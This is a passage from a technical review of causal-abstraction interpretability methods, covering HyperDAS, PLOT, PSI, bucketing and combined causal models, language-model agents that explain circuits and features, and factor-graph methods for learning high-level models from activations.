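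Sun and colleagues also found that for names three tokens long, HyperDAS usually copied from the last token of the name in the source and wrote to the second-to-last token in the base. This is strange because a token that holds the city's country should be the right place both to read the country and to change it. A version that had to treat the base and source alike averaged only 76.9%, barely better than MDAS. Most of the drop came from verbs, and on cities this version did slightly better than the original. But when they trained one such hypernetwork for all five types, it scored 54.8%, not far above the score from changing nothing. So it is unclear how much of the 84.7% reflects a better account of where the model stores its facts.

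### PLOT: comparing effects before training

PLOT starts from the observation that swaps in the algorithm and in the network both change the answer to the same task. If a site holds the carry, swapping that site's contents should have the same effect on the network's answer for each pair as swapping the carry has on the algorithm's answer.

For example, in the five pairs of sums in this report's first table, which use invented network outputs, swapping the carry in the algorithm changes the answers by −10, −10, +10, 0 and 0. Swapping the neuron in the network changes them by −10, −10, 0, 0 and 0. The squared distance between these two lists is 100. A neuron with no influence would have a list of all zeros, which is at a squared distance of 300 from the algorithm's list, so the first neuron is the better match. In practice, PLOT usually compares changes in the probabilities of the possible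 outputs.

To match several variables with many sites at once, Chang and colleagues use optimal transport, a mathematical method for moving quantities from one set of places to another at the lowest total cost. Let $u_i$ be the list of effects for variable $i$, and $v_j$ the list for site $j$. PLOT chooses weights $\Pi_{ij}$ that minimise

$$\sum_{i,j} \Pi_{ij}\,\lVert u_i - v_j \rVert^2$$

Each variable has a fixed total weight to distribute among the sites. In the basic version, each site must also receive a fixed amount, which is a poor fit when most layers are unrelated to the variable. A second version relaxes this requirement, and it chose layers better in the language model experiment. Both versions include a small term that spreads the weights out and makes the problem faster to solve.

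PLOT can run in stages, matching variables first to whole layers and then to smaller parts of the best-matching layer. A researcher can then swap the best-matching parts directly, with strengths tuned on separate pairs, or run DAS only in that layer.

Chang and colleagues first tried this on small networks. For a recurrent network that adds four-bit binary numbers, DAS guided by PLOT matched the 99.1% IIA of a full DAS search and was about 3.6 times faster. They then turned to multiple-choice questions in Gemma-2-2B, where the two variables are the position of the correct choice and the letter that labels it:

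| Method | Position, IIA (%) | Letter, IIA (%) | Average (%) | Time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full DAS | 92.2 | 87.0 | 89.6 | 510 |
| DAS guided by PLOT | 88.1 | 86.9 | 87.5 | 25 |
| PLOT alone | 76.4 | 95.8 | 86.1 | 68 |
| Learned mask over principal components | 77.0 | 94.4 | 85.7 | 15 |

With guidance from PLOT, DAS ran about 20 times faster but scored two points lower. The speed-ups are roughly what one would expect from skipping most of the search, since there are four time steps to try in the small network and 26 layers in Gemma.

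PLOT alone comes within 3.5 points of full DAS on average, but it does better than DAS on the letter and 16 points worse on the position, which is the more interesting variable because it comes before the model's final output. PLOT also barely beats the last method in the table, which learns which of the main directions of variation in a layer to swap and takes less than a quarter of the time. PLOT is therefore most useful as a quick way to choose a layer for DAS. It needs the high-level model to compute the effects $u_i$, and that model stays fixed throughout.

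### Programmable Semantic Interventions: a list of answers and a rule

With PSI (November 2026), the investigator lists the answers the variable can produce for each prompt and writes a rule for how a swap should change the answer.

Muratore and Mathis illustrate this with the position of the correct choice. The base prompt reads "Coconuts are brown. What color are coconuts?" and offers four colours labelled X, C, P and A, with brown second. The list is the four labels in order. An investigator can write it without knowing that brown is correct or how a model would work this out.

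The language model supplies the rest. Suppose it gives C a probability of 0.70 and each of the other labels 0.05, with the remaining 0.15 going to tokens outside the list. PSI considers only how the probability divides among the listed answers $o_1, \dots, o_k$:

$$q_i(x) = \frac{p(o_i \mid x)}{\sum_j p(o_j \mid x)}$$

This gives 0.82 for the second position and 0.06 for each of the others. Suppose the choices in the source question are labelled K, B, Q and D, and the model prefers the fourth. After the swap, the base should have the source's probabilities for the four positions, so the model should answer A, the fourth label in the base prompt. If it answers D, the swap has copied the letter, and if it still answers C, the swap has had no effect.

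Training adjusts the subspace to bring the probabilities after the swap closer to this target. For RAVEL, the rule also requires the base prompt's probabilities to stay unchanged when that prompt asks about a different attribute.

PSI can also pair prompts at random, so the investigator doesn't need to match them carefully. On the MIB benchmark's multiple-choice questions and sums, PSI at its best layer equalled or beat the published DAS scores in ten of twelve cases and trailed by about a point in the other two, but it had more data and longer training. When Muratore and Mathis gave both methods the same budget on one variable, they performed about equally well, with DAS scoring 91.7% and different versions of PSI scoring between 89% and 92%. On RAVEL, PSI trailed DAS for every attribute in both models. PSI takes its targets from the model's own answers, which can be wrong. For a city's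 continent, the model's top answer on the list was correct on 44% of prompts.

Relying on the model's answers can also be an advantage, because an interchange intervention is supposed to copy what the model has computed, including mistakes that an answer key would leave out. Muratore and Mathis gave Gemma-2-2B science questions that no short algorithm could answer, and it got about 80% of them right. In swaps where the model had answered the source question wrongly, PSI made it give that wrong answer to the base question 86% of the time, compared with 72% for a subspace trained on the correct answers.

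The same list allows a researcher to steer the model without a source prompt. Muratore and Mathis train a controller alongside the subspace to do this. The controller compares the probabilities the researcher wants with the current ones and changes the activations within the subspace to match. On multiple-choice questions, the model gave the requested answer in 94.8% of held-out cases. With the same controller, the rate was 81.7% in a subspace from DAS and 34.2% in a random one. For the carry, the success rate with PSI was only 63.7%, where chance is 50%.

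### What the investigator still has to know

The answer list for a multiple-choice question is easy to write because the labels are in the prompt, but Muratore and Mathis acknowledge that writing the list for the carry requires solving the task.

Protein folding would be harder still. To test an intermediate variable in a network that predicts protein structures, a researcher would need to list the structures the network should predict for each value of that variable. Anyone who could do this would already understand a good deal about how to solve the problem. PSI therefore helps most with tasks like the science questions, where the possible answers are obvious, even if it is unclear how to reach them.

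Even there, it explains less than an algorithm would. A successful swap shows that a subspace controls which position the model selects, but not how scientific information in the model led to that selection, because the list and the rule contain no graph of earlier steps.

All these methods also require the researcher to name the variable. HyperDAS needs a description of it, PLOT needs its effects and PSI needs its possible answers. A researcher who believed that the Othello network tracked black and white pieces could use any of these methods to search for "black" more efficiently, but none would lead them to try "mine" instead. Mueller and colleagues propose using language models to generate hypotheses, which could then be tested with methods such as DAS.

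## Revising and generating hypotheses automatically

A researcher who tested "this square is black" on the Othello network would get a mediocre IIA, which wouldn't show that the failures depend on whose turn it is. They could spot this by looking at the pairs one by one, and might then guess that the network stores "mine" instead of "black".

Several recent methods try to learn from failed tests like this one. They still check a high-level explanation by intervening on the network, but researchers don't have to start with the right one. Some sort the inputs by which swaps succeed. Others rely on agents, which are language models that can run experiments, read the results and choose what to try next.

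### Different models for different inputs

In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) start from a case where no single algorithm fits well. They trained GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model, to add three numbers from 1 to 10 until it made no mistakes. They then used DAS to test seven high-level models, each with one intermediate variable. The variable was one of the numbers ($X$, $Y$ or $Z$), the sum of two of them, or the total.

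Up to layer 4, DAS could find each number separately, and by layer 11 it could find only the total. In the layers between, $X+Y$ fitted better than the other two pairs, probably because GPT-2 reads from left to right and has no access to $Z$ while it processes $Y$, but the fit was only partial. The total fitted perfectly at every layer, which isn't very informative, since something in each layer has to determine the answer.

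Perhaps the network has already added $X$ and $Y$ by layer 7 for some sums but not for others. A combined causal model can express this. It divides the inputs into groups, applies a different high-level model to each group, and switches off the variables of the other models. In one illustration, the output is

$$O = \begin{cases} P_{XY} + z & \text{if } x \le 3 \\ x + P_{YZ} & \text{if } 3 < x \le 6 \\ P_{XYZ} & \text{if } x > 6 \end{cases}$$

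where $P_{XY}$ is a variable that holds $x+y$, and so on. For 2 + 5 + 9, this model first computes 7 and then adds 9. For 5 + 5 + 9, it first computes 14 and then adds 5.

The danger is that a combined model can fit perfectly by saying nothing. If every input goes to the model whose only variable is the total, every swap succeeds and we learn nothing about how the network adds. Pîslar and colleagues therefore report a second number next to the IIA, which they call strength. It is the share of inputs assigned to a model other than this trivial one:

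$$\text{strength} = 1 - \frac{\text{inputs assigned to the trivial model}}{\text{all inputs}}$$

A researcher sets a minimum IIA, and an algorithm then tries to explain as many inputs as possible. For each candidate model, it records whether swaps between each pair of inputs succeed in both directions, one or neither. It builds a group from the inputs with the most successes and stops before the group's average falls below the minimum. It assigns the largest group to the corresponding candidate, then repeats the process with the remaining inputs. It assigns any inputs left at the end to the trivial model.

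At layer 7 of the addition network, combinations explained more inputs than any of their component models when the required IIA was between 90% and 100%, but not when it was 80%. The differences were larger on the second task, which had 64 logical expressions, such as "not (not X and Y)". At layer 10, with a required IIA of 100%, single models explained at most about half of the expressions, while one combination explained 75% and another 88%. Combinations again had no advantage at 80%, because each single model already covered every expression.

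These results are somewhat inflated, because the algorithm picks inputs whose swaps with each other succeeded and then calculates the IIA from the same swaps. With only two possible answers, many swaps should leave the answer unchanged, and those would succeed even at a site with no effect. The groups are lists of inputs, with no rule describing what the members have in common. Researchers still have to write all the candidate models, so if the right one is missing, the algorithm can only leave more inputs unexplained.

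### Sorting inputs into buckets

Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, use a similar record of swaps to work out what a hypothesis is missing. Their method has four steps:

1. Choose a task and keep only the inputs that the network gets right.
2. Find a site for the hypothesised variable, for example with DAS.
3. Draw a graph with one point for each input, and link two inputs if the swap works in both directions. Then look for large groups in which almost every pair is linked.
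4. Train a classifier to predict which group, or bucket, a new input belongs to, and see which properties of the input it uses.

A clique is a group in which every pair is linked. Li and colleagues search for approximate cliques, because finding the largest exact one is computationally hard in general and one unlucky swap would break up a good group. Their algorithm starts from each of the ten best-connected inputs and adds others one at a time, as long as at least 98% of the pairs in the group are linked. It then removes the largest group it finds and searches again among the remaining inputs.

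They first tried this on a logic task in which GPT-2 small reads six tokens and has to work out whether a formula is true:

$$o_5 = (o_1 \land o_2) \lor o_3$$

Here $o_1$ means that the third and fifth tokens differ, $o_2$ that the first and sixth differ, and $o_3$ that the second and fourth are the same. After training, the network was right 99.7% of the time. But it could have learned $(o_1 \lor o_3) \land (o_2 \lor o_3)$ instead, which always gives the same answer.

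Li and colleagues began with a high-level model that had no intermediate steps, only the output $o_5$. DAS found $o_5$ almost perfectly at the end of the prompt, as expected. It also found an earlier site in layer 7 where the IIA was about 0.78. A site with no effect would get about 0.53 on random pairs, so this site evidently affects the answer but doesn't hold all of it.

The buckets explain why. Write $o_4$ for $o_1 \land o_2$. In the first bucket, $o_4$ was false, and in the other it was true. This is what should happen if the site holds only $o_3$. A swap then combines the base's $o_4$ with the source's $o_3$, while the high-level model predicts the source's whole answer:

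| Base | Source | Predicted output | Output if the site holds only $o_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $o_4$ false, $o_3$ true | $o_4$ false, $o_3$ false | False | False |
| $o_4$ false, $o_3$ false | $o_4$ false, $o_3$ true | True | True |
| $o_4$ false, $o_3$ false | $o_4$ true, $o_3$ false | True | False |
| $o_4$ true, $o_3$ true | $o_4$ false, $o_3$ false | False | True |

When $o_4$ is false in both inputs, $o_5$ is the same as $o_3$, so a site that holds only $o_3$ looks as though it holds the full answer. The mismatches appear when $o_4$ differs between them. If $o_1$, $o_2$ and $o_3$ are each true half the time, independently, a site that held only $o_3$ would have an IIA of 13/16, or 81%, on random pairs, close to the 78% found with DAS.

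So the output depends on two variables, $o_4$ and $o_3$. Li and colleagues then repeated the procedure with $o_4$ as the hypothesis. DAS located it almost perfectly at one site in layer 7 and only partly at an earlier site in layer 5. The buckets for the layer 5 site separated inputs by whether $o_1$ was true, which suggested splitting $o_4$ into $o_1$ and $o_2$. In the resulting full hierarchy, $o_1$ and $o_2$ determine $o_4$, and $o_4$ and $o_3$ determine $o_5$. The network seems to compute the first formula, since the second has no step that computes $o_1 \land o_2$.

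The second split is weaker evidence than the first. If $o_1$ is false for every input in a bucket, $o_4$ is false for all of them too, so no swap within that bucket should change anything, and a site with no effect would also pass. A direct search with DAS adds some support, since it also located $o_1$ at the layer 5 site and $o_3$ at the first layer 7 site.

Li and colleagues had a good idea of what to look for, although they describe this as recovering the high-level model from scratch. To find out what separated the buckets, they gave a classifier the truth values of $o_1$, $o_2$ and $o_3$, which they knew because they had designed the task. A second classifier, given sparse autoencoder features from the network instead, made mostly the same predictions. This suggests that the boundary is real, but someone would still have to work out what those features mean. In the Othello case, bucketing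 should produce one bucket for each player's turn, and a researcher would have to notice that the buckets differ by whose turn it is.

### Tracking which things go together

A better test is a problem where the answer was not built into the task. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) studies how language models keep track of related things in a text. To answer "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie. Who loves pie?", the model has to connect pie with Ann. Earlier researchers had mostly concluded that models do this by position. In this example, the model would find pie in the second clause and return the name from that clause. The best evidence for this came from texts with only two or three clauses.

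Gur-Arieh and colleagues designed swaps that distinguish this mechanism from two others. Suppose the base text says that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and asks what Tim loves. In the source text, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is about Ann. After the swap, there are four likely answers:

- **Jam**, if the swap copied the position of the clause, since Ann is second in the source.
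- **Ale**, if it copied the name "Ann", which the model then looks up in the base.
- **Pie**, if it copied a pointer to the source's answer.
- **Tea**, if it had no effect.

When the list had 20 clauses, position controlled the answer near the beginning and end but accounted for only about 20% of answers in the middle. There, the model relied more on the name and the pointer, and when it used position, it often chose a nearby clause.

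The model might also have answered "pie" because the swap copied the answer itself. To check this, Gur-Arieh and colleagues replaced "pie" in the source with "cod", a word missing from the base. After the swap at the layer they were studying, the model did not answer "cod", so the swap had evidently copied a pointer, which had nothing to point to in the base. One layer later, after the model had looked up the answer, the same swap did make it answer "cod".

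They then combined all three mechanisms in one causal model, building on the work of Pîslar and colleagues. Instead of assigning each input to one mechanism, it adds up their contributions to the score of each clause $i$:

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}(i \mid i_P, \sigma^2) + w_{\text{lex}}\,\mathbf{1}[i = i_L] + w_{\text{ref}}\,\mathbf{1}[i = i_R]$$

The position, name and pointer terms give more weight to clauses $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ respectively. The position term is a bell curve that is wider in the middle of the list. The other two each add weight to a single clause, by an amount that depends on where that clause is in the list. In Gemma-2-2B, the predicted probabilities had an average similarity of 0.95 to the model's actual ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. The position term alone scored 0.44, worse than the 0.50 from treating every clause as equally likely.

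Li and colleagues gave their bucketing method only the position hypothesis and texts with ten clauses. Just 24% of pairs were linked. One bucket consisted mainly of questions about the first three clauses and the last one, and the other of questions about the six in between. This rule also worked on new texts, where swaps within the first bucket had an IIA of 90%. The IIA rose to 98% when a classifier using sparse autoencoder features assigned the texts instead.

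Bucketing therefore showed where the position hypothesis fails without anyone plotting the results clause by clause, but it didn't show what the model does in the middle of the list. Gur-Arieh and colleagues worked that out by proposing two more mechanisms and writing pairs of texts for which the three mechanisms lead to different predictions.

The results on RAVEL, a dataset of facts about cities and other entities, are harder to interpret. Li and colleagues trained a subspace in Llama-3.1-8B to hold a city's language and nothing else, but its IIA on new examples was only 14.3%. With bucketing, they found one group of English-speaking cities and one of Spanish-speaking cities, each with an IIA of about 98%, and a remainder where the subspace rarely worked. They concluded that the subspace separates a few major languages but loses finer distinctions.

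A simpler possibility is that the subspace does nothing. Swapping the language of two English-speaking cities should leave the answer as English, so a subspace with no effect would also produce an English bucket and a Spanish bucket. Ruling this out would require looking only at swaps that should change the answer. Bucketing is more informative for the position hypothesis because the first bucket mixes several positions, so many of the swaps inside it should have an effect.

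Li and colleagues call their method "a structured program search" and acknowledge that it needs a task and a candidate explanation to start from. They have tested it mostly on hypotheses with a single variable.

### Agents that explain circuits

After bucketing, a person still has to interpret each pattern. A language model can also try to do this by reading a table of results and writing down a guess. Earlier systems of this kind mostly described single neurons or features, but some recent agents analyse circuits, the small sets of network components that account for a particular behaviour. The agent receives a circuit that someone has already located and has to explain what each component does.

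Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, built an interpretability agent from Claude Opus 4.1 and tested it on six circuits with published explanations. In each round, the agent wrote three to five hypotheses about a component and chose experiments to test them, including swaps on prompts it had written. It averaged 4.5 rounds per component. For comparison, they gave the same language model a fixed set of results and asked for an explanation in one step. Both versions often came close to the published explanations, but the agent had no consistent advantage.

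Claude could also give at least one of the answers from memory. One circuit completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ..." with the name "Mary". When Haklay and colleagues asked about it without running any experiments, Claude listed many of its components by layer and number and described their roles, though its output during the analysis had shown no sign that it recognised the task. For another circuit, Claude could guess an algorithm close to the published one.

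To test whether Claude was using the evidence, Haklay and colleagues mixed the experimental results with scrambled ones. Performance fell sharply once the scrambled results made up more than 70% of the mixture, so memory alone can't explain Claude's performance. Below that level, performance changed little, either because Claude remembered the answer or because it could still make out the pattern.

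Published explanations are not always reliable either. Researchers had described one attention head (a component that moves information between tokens) as attending to the previous token, but in 150 ordinary texts it attended most strongly to that token only 42% of the time. Haklay and colleagues therefore propose a check that needs no published answer. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely affect the network. This can show whether an agent has grouped the right heads together, but not whether its description of them is correct.

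Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, reduce the memory problem by using less familiar circuits. Their benchmark has 84 small transformers, trained to carry out known programs such as calculating what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". The source code shows what each of the 163 components should do. Their agent, HyVE, observes a component, proposes a role for it and tests the proposal by intervening, with up to three attempts. It produced these results with four language models:

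| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Qwen-3-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct type of role | 76% | 79% | 74% | 67% |
| Quality of role description (0 to 1) | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| Correct description of the whole task | 83% | 75% | 63% | 25% |
| Code that ran without errors | 80% | 93% | 52% | 62% |
| Quality of planned tests (0 to 2) | 1.41 | 1.24 | 1.71 | 0.71 |

The result in the first row is less impressive than it looks, because there are only five types of role and always choosing the most common one would be right 44% of the time. Describing exactly what a component does was much harder.

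In a sample of 17 components that people rated, the three stronger models' hypotheses almost always followed from what the models had observed. The problems came when the models tried to test them. GPT-5.4 planned the best tests, but almost half its code failed. Claude's code usually ran, but its tests were more likely to check only part of the claim. One agent proposed that a component detected spam by combining information from earlier tokens, then planned a test that didn't check the part about earlier tokens.

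Skipping the tests reduced the share of tasks described correctly by only 1 to 14 percentage points, depending on the model. Agents can evidently work out much of what a small network does without testing their explanation of how it works. Khan and colleagues also gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, using the same Claude model. It described the whole task correctly as often as HyVE, about 77% of the time, but intervened on the network in only 15 cases. In four others, it inferred the task from the example inputs and outputs without loading the network.

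Khan and colleagues then tried a circuit of ten components that adds three numbers in Llama-3-8B, a normally trained language model. Claude described eight components correctly and two partly. GPT-5.4 got six right and three partly right, but Gemini got one right and seven wrong. Gemini's usual mistake was treating a signal related to the answer as one that the network used.

An agent that also had to find the circuit could explain the wrong one if it relied on a faithfulness score. Automatic circuit searches commonly use this score, which measures how closely a circuit reproduces the full network's output. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compares pairs of same-sized circuits found by the same search method. The worse circuit got the better score in 13% to 24% of pairs, depending on the method.

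### Agents that look for features

Other agents work with sparse autoencoder features, where the hypothesis is a short description of what activates a feature. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) let an agent write such a description, create prompts that should and should not activate the feature, and revise the description based on the results. One feature's original label was about technology and troubleshooting, but the agent found that informal French mattered most for activating it.

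Marin-Llobet and Ferrando report that a revised description ranked first for 64% of features when GPT-4o mini wrote the revisions, 79% when Gemini 2.5 Pro did, and 83% when Claude 4 Sonnet did. But they compared one original description with up to four revisions. If all five were equally good, a revision would rank first 80% of the time. The Gemini and Claude results are close to that rate, and the GPT-4o mini result is below it. The French example shows that revision can help, but these figures don't show that it usually does.

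A second agent in the same system looks for relevant features by comparing their activations on different groups of prompts. Someone has to label those groups first, for example by language, and Marin-Llobet and Ferrando say that a fully unsupervised version has not yet been built.

Tan, He and colleagues (2026) also gave agents the concept in a more recent benchmark, *SAEScientist-Bench*. They asked ten agents to find the best feature for each of 20 concepts, such as cats or Portuguese, among 131,072 features of Gemma-2-9B. The best agent, which used Kimi K3, scored 66 overall, while features chosen by experts scored 86. Agents came close to the experts at finding features that respond to the right texts (93 for the best agent, 99 for the experts). They did much worse at finding features that move the model's writing towards the concept when activated artificially (31 for the best agent,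 58 for the experts).

Agents often designed good experiments and then misread the results. Claude Opus 5 rejected one candidate feature for "cat" after noticing that it responded more strongly to "Copycat killer" than to sentences about cats. But when looking for a Portuguese feature, it wrote the same sentence in three languages as a control, then submitted a feature that activated more strongly on the English version (4.50) than on the Portuguese one (3.81).

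### How much people still define

The agents described so far receive the circuit, the concept or the groups of prompts. *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) instead describes a system that starts with a research topic. A person provides the topic and decides how to judge the results. Its agents then search a database of 13,000 studies of how AI models work, propose a mechanism, choose from 32 experimental methods, check their conclusions and revise them if necessary.

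In one investigation, the agents studied how language models distinguish facts from people's beliefs. Suppose a model is told that James believes the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles. It should still answer "New Jersey" when asked where the final is, and "Los Angeles" when asked where James thinks it is. In Pythia-1B, a small open model, the agents found that disabling one attention head reduced accuracy on questions about belief from 86% to 34%. Disabling a different group of heads reduced accuracy on questions about facts from 78% to 21% and raised accuracy on questions about belief to 100%.

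No one had told the system which heads to look for or that the two jobs would be separate, so it seems fair to call this a discovery. The result still falls short of a high-level causal model. Disabling a head shows that the answers to some questions depend on it, but not what variable it holds or how the network computes that variable. The research question was not new either, since earlier researchers had shown that models confuse facts with beliefs.

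The other methods are better described as searches. With combined models, the search is limited to a list that researchers have written. Bucketing can go beyond such a list, and in the logic task it revealed a variable missing from the hypothesis. To name that variable, though, Li and colleagues relied on properties of the input they already understood. Agents have a much larger vocabulary, but they too have to describe what they find in terms they know, and so far they are unreliable at checking whether the description is true.

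This matters most for networks that do things people don't understand, such as predicting how proteins fold. Bucketing could start without any theory of folding, using only the predicted structure as its variable. It might show that swaps work within each of two groups of proteins but not between them. If the groups differed in a property that biologists already measure, a researcher or an agent could probably identify it and add it to the high-level model. If they differed in a way that nobody has a name for, the method would show that a variable was missing without identifying it.

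## Learning the high-level model from activations

A researcher can include a variable in a causal model before knowing what it means. With the protein network, they could first work out which neurons act together, how the combined value of one group depends on the others, and what happens when that value changes, then interpret the value biologically later. The most ambitious unsupervised methods take this approach and learn the variables, the graph and the rules together from recorded activations.

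Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar make the fullest case for learning the high-level model from activations. They prove that, under certain assumptions, only one high-level model fits the data, apart from harmless relabelling. Earlier attempts show why they needed such assumptions.

### Grouping states by their effects

The approach began with causal feature learning, which groups detailed states that have the same effects. *Visual Causal Feature Learning* (Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt, 2014) applied this idea to images that influence some behaviour. Suppose a horizontal bar in an image makes the behaviour more likely, while a vertical bar predicts the behaviour only because a hidden condition tends to produce both the vertical bar and the behaviour. Adding a vertical bar to an image doesn't affect the behaviour, so the method sorts images only by whether they contain a horizontal bar.

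In that study, someone still had to specify the behaviour. The same researchers removed this requirement in *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* (2015), where the effect is a detailed recording, for example of many neurons in a brain. Images $i_1$ and $i_2$ belong to the same class if

$$P(j \mid \mathrm{man}(i_1)) = P(j \mid \mathrm{man}(i_2)) \quad \text{for every recording } j$$

where $\mathrm{man}(i)$ means that the experimenter chooses to show image $i$. The method groups recordings in a similar way, by how likely each image is to produce them.

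The test used 10,000 images and 100 simulated neurons. A horizontal bar usually made half of the neurons fire in a single pulse, and a vertical bar usually made them fire in a rhythm. The other half sometimes fired in a rhythm unrelated to the image. Sorting the recordings by their causes recovered the four kinds of image (horizontal bar, vertical bar, both or neither) and the four kinds of response. Sorting them by similarity would have split them according to the unrelated rhythm.

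Chalupka, Bischoff and colleagues (2016), in *Unsupervised Discovery of El Niño Using Causal Feature Learning*, then tried real data: 13,140 pairs of maps showing winds and sea temperatures over the equatorial Pacific. They chose to look for four states of each. One temperature state turned out to be El Niño, the recurrent warming of the eastern Pacific, and another was its cold counterpart, La Niña. In each of these two states, over 75% of the weekly maps passed the usual threshold for at least a mild episode. Sorting the temperature maps without using the winds did not find El Niño. (Nobody can experiment on the Pacific, so some of the distinctions may reflect correlation only.)

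Causal feature learning relates one cause to one effect, but an explanation of a neural network's algorithm also needs the intermediate steps. In an addition network, for example, the cause could be the input and the effect the answer. Then 27 + 64 and 50 + 41 belong to the same class because both give 91, although only the first sum has a carry. As Chalupka and colleagues acknowledge, the strict definition of a class also gives useful groups only in exceptional cases. In most systems, nearly every detailed state has slightly different effects from every other.

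### Too many consistent models

Most later methods based on the formal definition of causal abstraction learn only the map between two levels and need data from both. In *Causal Abstraction Learning based on the Semantic Embedding Principle*, D'Acunto, Zennaro and colleagues (2025) learn a linear map without interventions or samples paired across the levels, and test it on simulated and brain data. But someone must choose the high-level variables before collecting samples of them, and for a neural network we have samples only of the activations.

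*Towards Computing an Optimal Abstraction for Structural Causal Models* (2022) highlights that consistency is a weak requirement without high-level data. A model with one variable that never changes is consistent with any network, because no intervention contradicts it. *Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning* (Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas, 2023) therefore measures an abstraction's information loss as well as its consistency. Different measures led to different abstractions.

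Losing information can also make an intervention ambiguous. Xia and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, give the example of total cholesterol, the sum of a type that raises the risk of heart disease and a type that lowers it. Increasing the total could raise or lower the risk, depending on which type goes up. They let each high-level value stand for a distribution over low-level values, so that its effect is an average over that distribution. Intervening on a variable learned from a neural network can be ambiguous in the same way if one value of the variable covers several activation patterns that affect later layers differently.

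In *Unsupervised Causal Abstraction*, Zhu, Mejia and colleagues (2024) use no high-level data. They expect many abstractions to be consistent, and choose the one whose variables capture the most variation in the low-level system, much as principal component analysis does. This excludes a variable that never changes. But if a network runs two unrelated calculations side by side, a model of either would be consistent, and this criterion would tend to favour the calculation that produces larger changes in the activations, which may not be the one that matters for the answer.

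Zhu and colleagues' method is also limited to linear systems, and each low-level variable can belong to only one high-level variable, which is a serious restriction for neural networks.

### Factors between neurons

Saulus and colleagues instead assume that neurons influence each other only through a small number of hidden factors. They represent this as a factor graph, in which arrows run from neurons to factors and from factors to other neurons. Romain Lopez and colleagues introduced this type of graph in 2022 to make it easier to learn causal graphs with many variables.

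Take a network with neurons $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_3$ in its first layer and $X_4$, $X_5$ and $X_6$ in its second. The matrix $A$ below has a row for each neuron in the first layer and a column for each neuron in the second, with a 1 wherever the first influences the second:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix}1&1&0\\1&1&1\\0&1&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix} \diamond \begin{pmatrix}1&1&0\\0&1&1\end{pmatrix} = Q \diamond R^\top$$

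The columns of $Q$ show which neurons feed each factor, and the rows of $R^\top$ show which neurons each factor feeds. Here $X_1$ and $X_2$ feed the factor $Z_1$, which feeds $X_4$ and $X_5$. $X_2$ and $X_3$ feed $Z_2$, which feeds $X_5$ and $X_6$.

The diamond works like matrix multiplication, but with "and" instead of multiplication and "or" instead of addition. An entry of $A$ is therefore 1 if at least one factor connects the corresponding two neurons. $X_2$ reaches $X_5$ through both factors, but the entry is still 1. The Boolean rank of the wiring is the smallest number of factors that can reproduce it, which is two here.

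We now add a third factor, $Z_3$, which takes its value from the three neurons in the second layer and feeds an output neuron. If we remove the neurons and keep only the factors, $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ both point to $Z_3$. This small graph and its rules are the high-level model.

A simple example shows why the high-level model is a causal abstraction of the network. Let $Z_1 = X_1 + X_2$ and $Z_2 = X_2 + X_3$, where $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_3$ are the first-layer neurons. The second-layer neurons are $X_4 = Z_1$, $X_5 = Z_1 + Z_2$ and $X_6 = Z_2$, and $Z_3$ is their sum. If the first layer holds 1, 2 and 3, then $Z_1 = 3$ and $Z_2 = 5$, so the second layer holds 3, 8 and 5, and $Z_3 = 16$. The high-level model computes the same value from $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ alone, using the rule $Z_3 = 2Z_1 + 2Z_2$.

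Suppose a researcher sets $X_4$ to 10. In the network, $Z_3$ becomes 10 + 8 + 5 = 23. In the high-level model, the corresponding intervention replaces only the part of the rule that came from $X_4$, which gives $Z_3 = 10 + Z_1 + 2Z_2 = 23$. The results agree, as the definition of causal abstraction requires.

Saulus and colleagues prove that this holds for every intervention that fixes the values of neurons, provided the network has the structure of a factor graph. The proof goes through the factors in order. If all the earlier factors match in the two models, the next factor has the same inputs in both and must match too.

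### Anchors make the factors unique

Nobody can observe the factors directly, and several sets of factors may be compatible with the same wiring. For instance, one factor could be split into two without any visible effect. To rule out such alternatives, Saulus and colleagues assume that every factor has anchors. An in-anchor is a neuron that feeds only one factor, and an out-anchor is a neuron fed by only one factor. In the example, $X_1$ is an in-anchor and $X_4$ an out-anchor for $Z_1$, while $X_3$ is an in-anchor and $X_6$ an out-anchor for $Z_2$. The assumption allows other neurons, such as $X_2$ and $X_5$, to be connected to both factors.

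Anchors let us identify the factors from $A$. $X_1$ feeds only $Z_1$, so its row in $A$, (1, 1, 0), lists exactly the neurons that $Z_1$ feeds. We do not need to know in advance that $X_1$ is an anchor, because the anchors are the neurons with the smallest rows. The row for $X_2$, (1, 1, 1), has every 1 in $X_1$'s row plus one more, so $X_2$ cannot be an anchor.

The smallest columns identify the out-anchors in the same way, and each lists the neurons that feed one factor. To match the rows with these columns, we check the entry where they cross, which is 1 if they belong to the same factor and 0 otherwise. For example, the row for $X_1$ has a 1 in the column for $X_4$ and a 0 in the column for $X_6$, so it matches the column for $X_4$ but not the one for $X_6$. Two anchored factorisations of the same wiring can therefore differ only in the order of the factors.

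Some wirings have no anchored factorisation:

$$\begin{pmatrix}0&1&1\\1&0&1\\1&1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

Three factors can reproduce this matrix, either one per row or one per column. The row version has no out-anchors and the column version has no in-anchors, so the theorem applies to neither.

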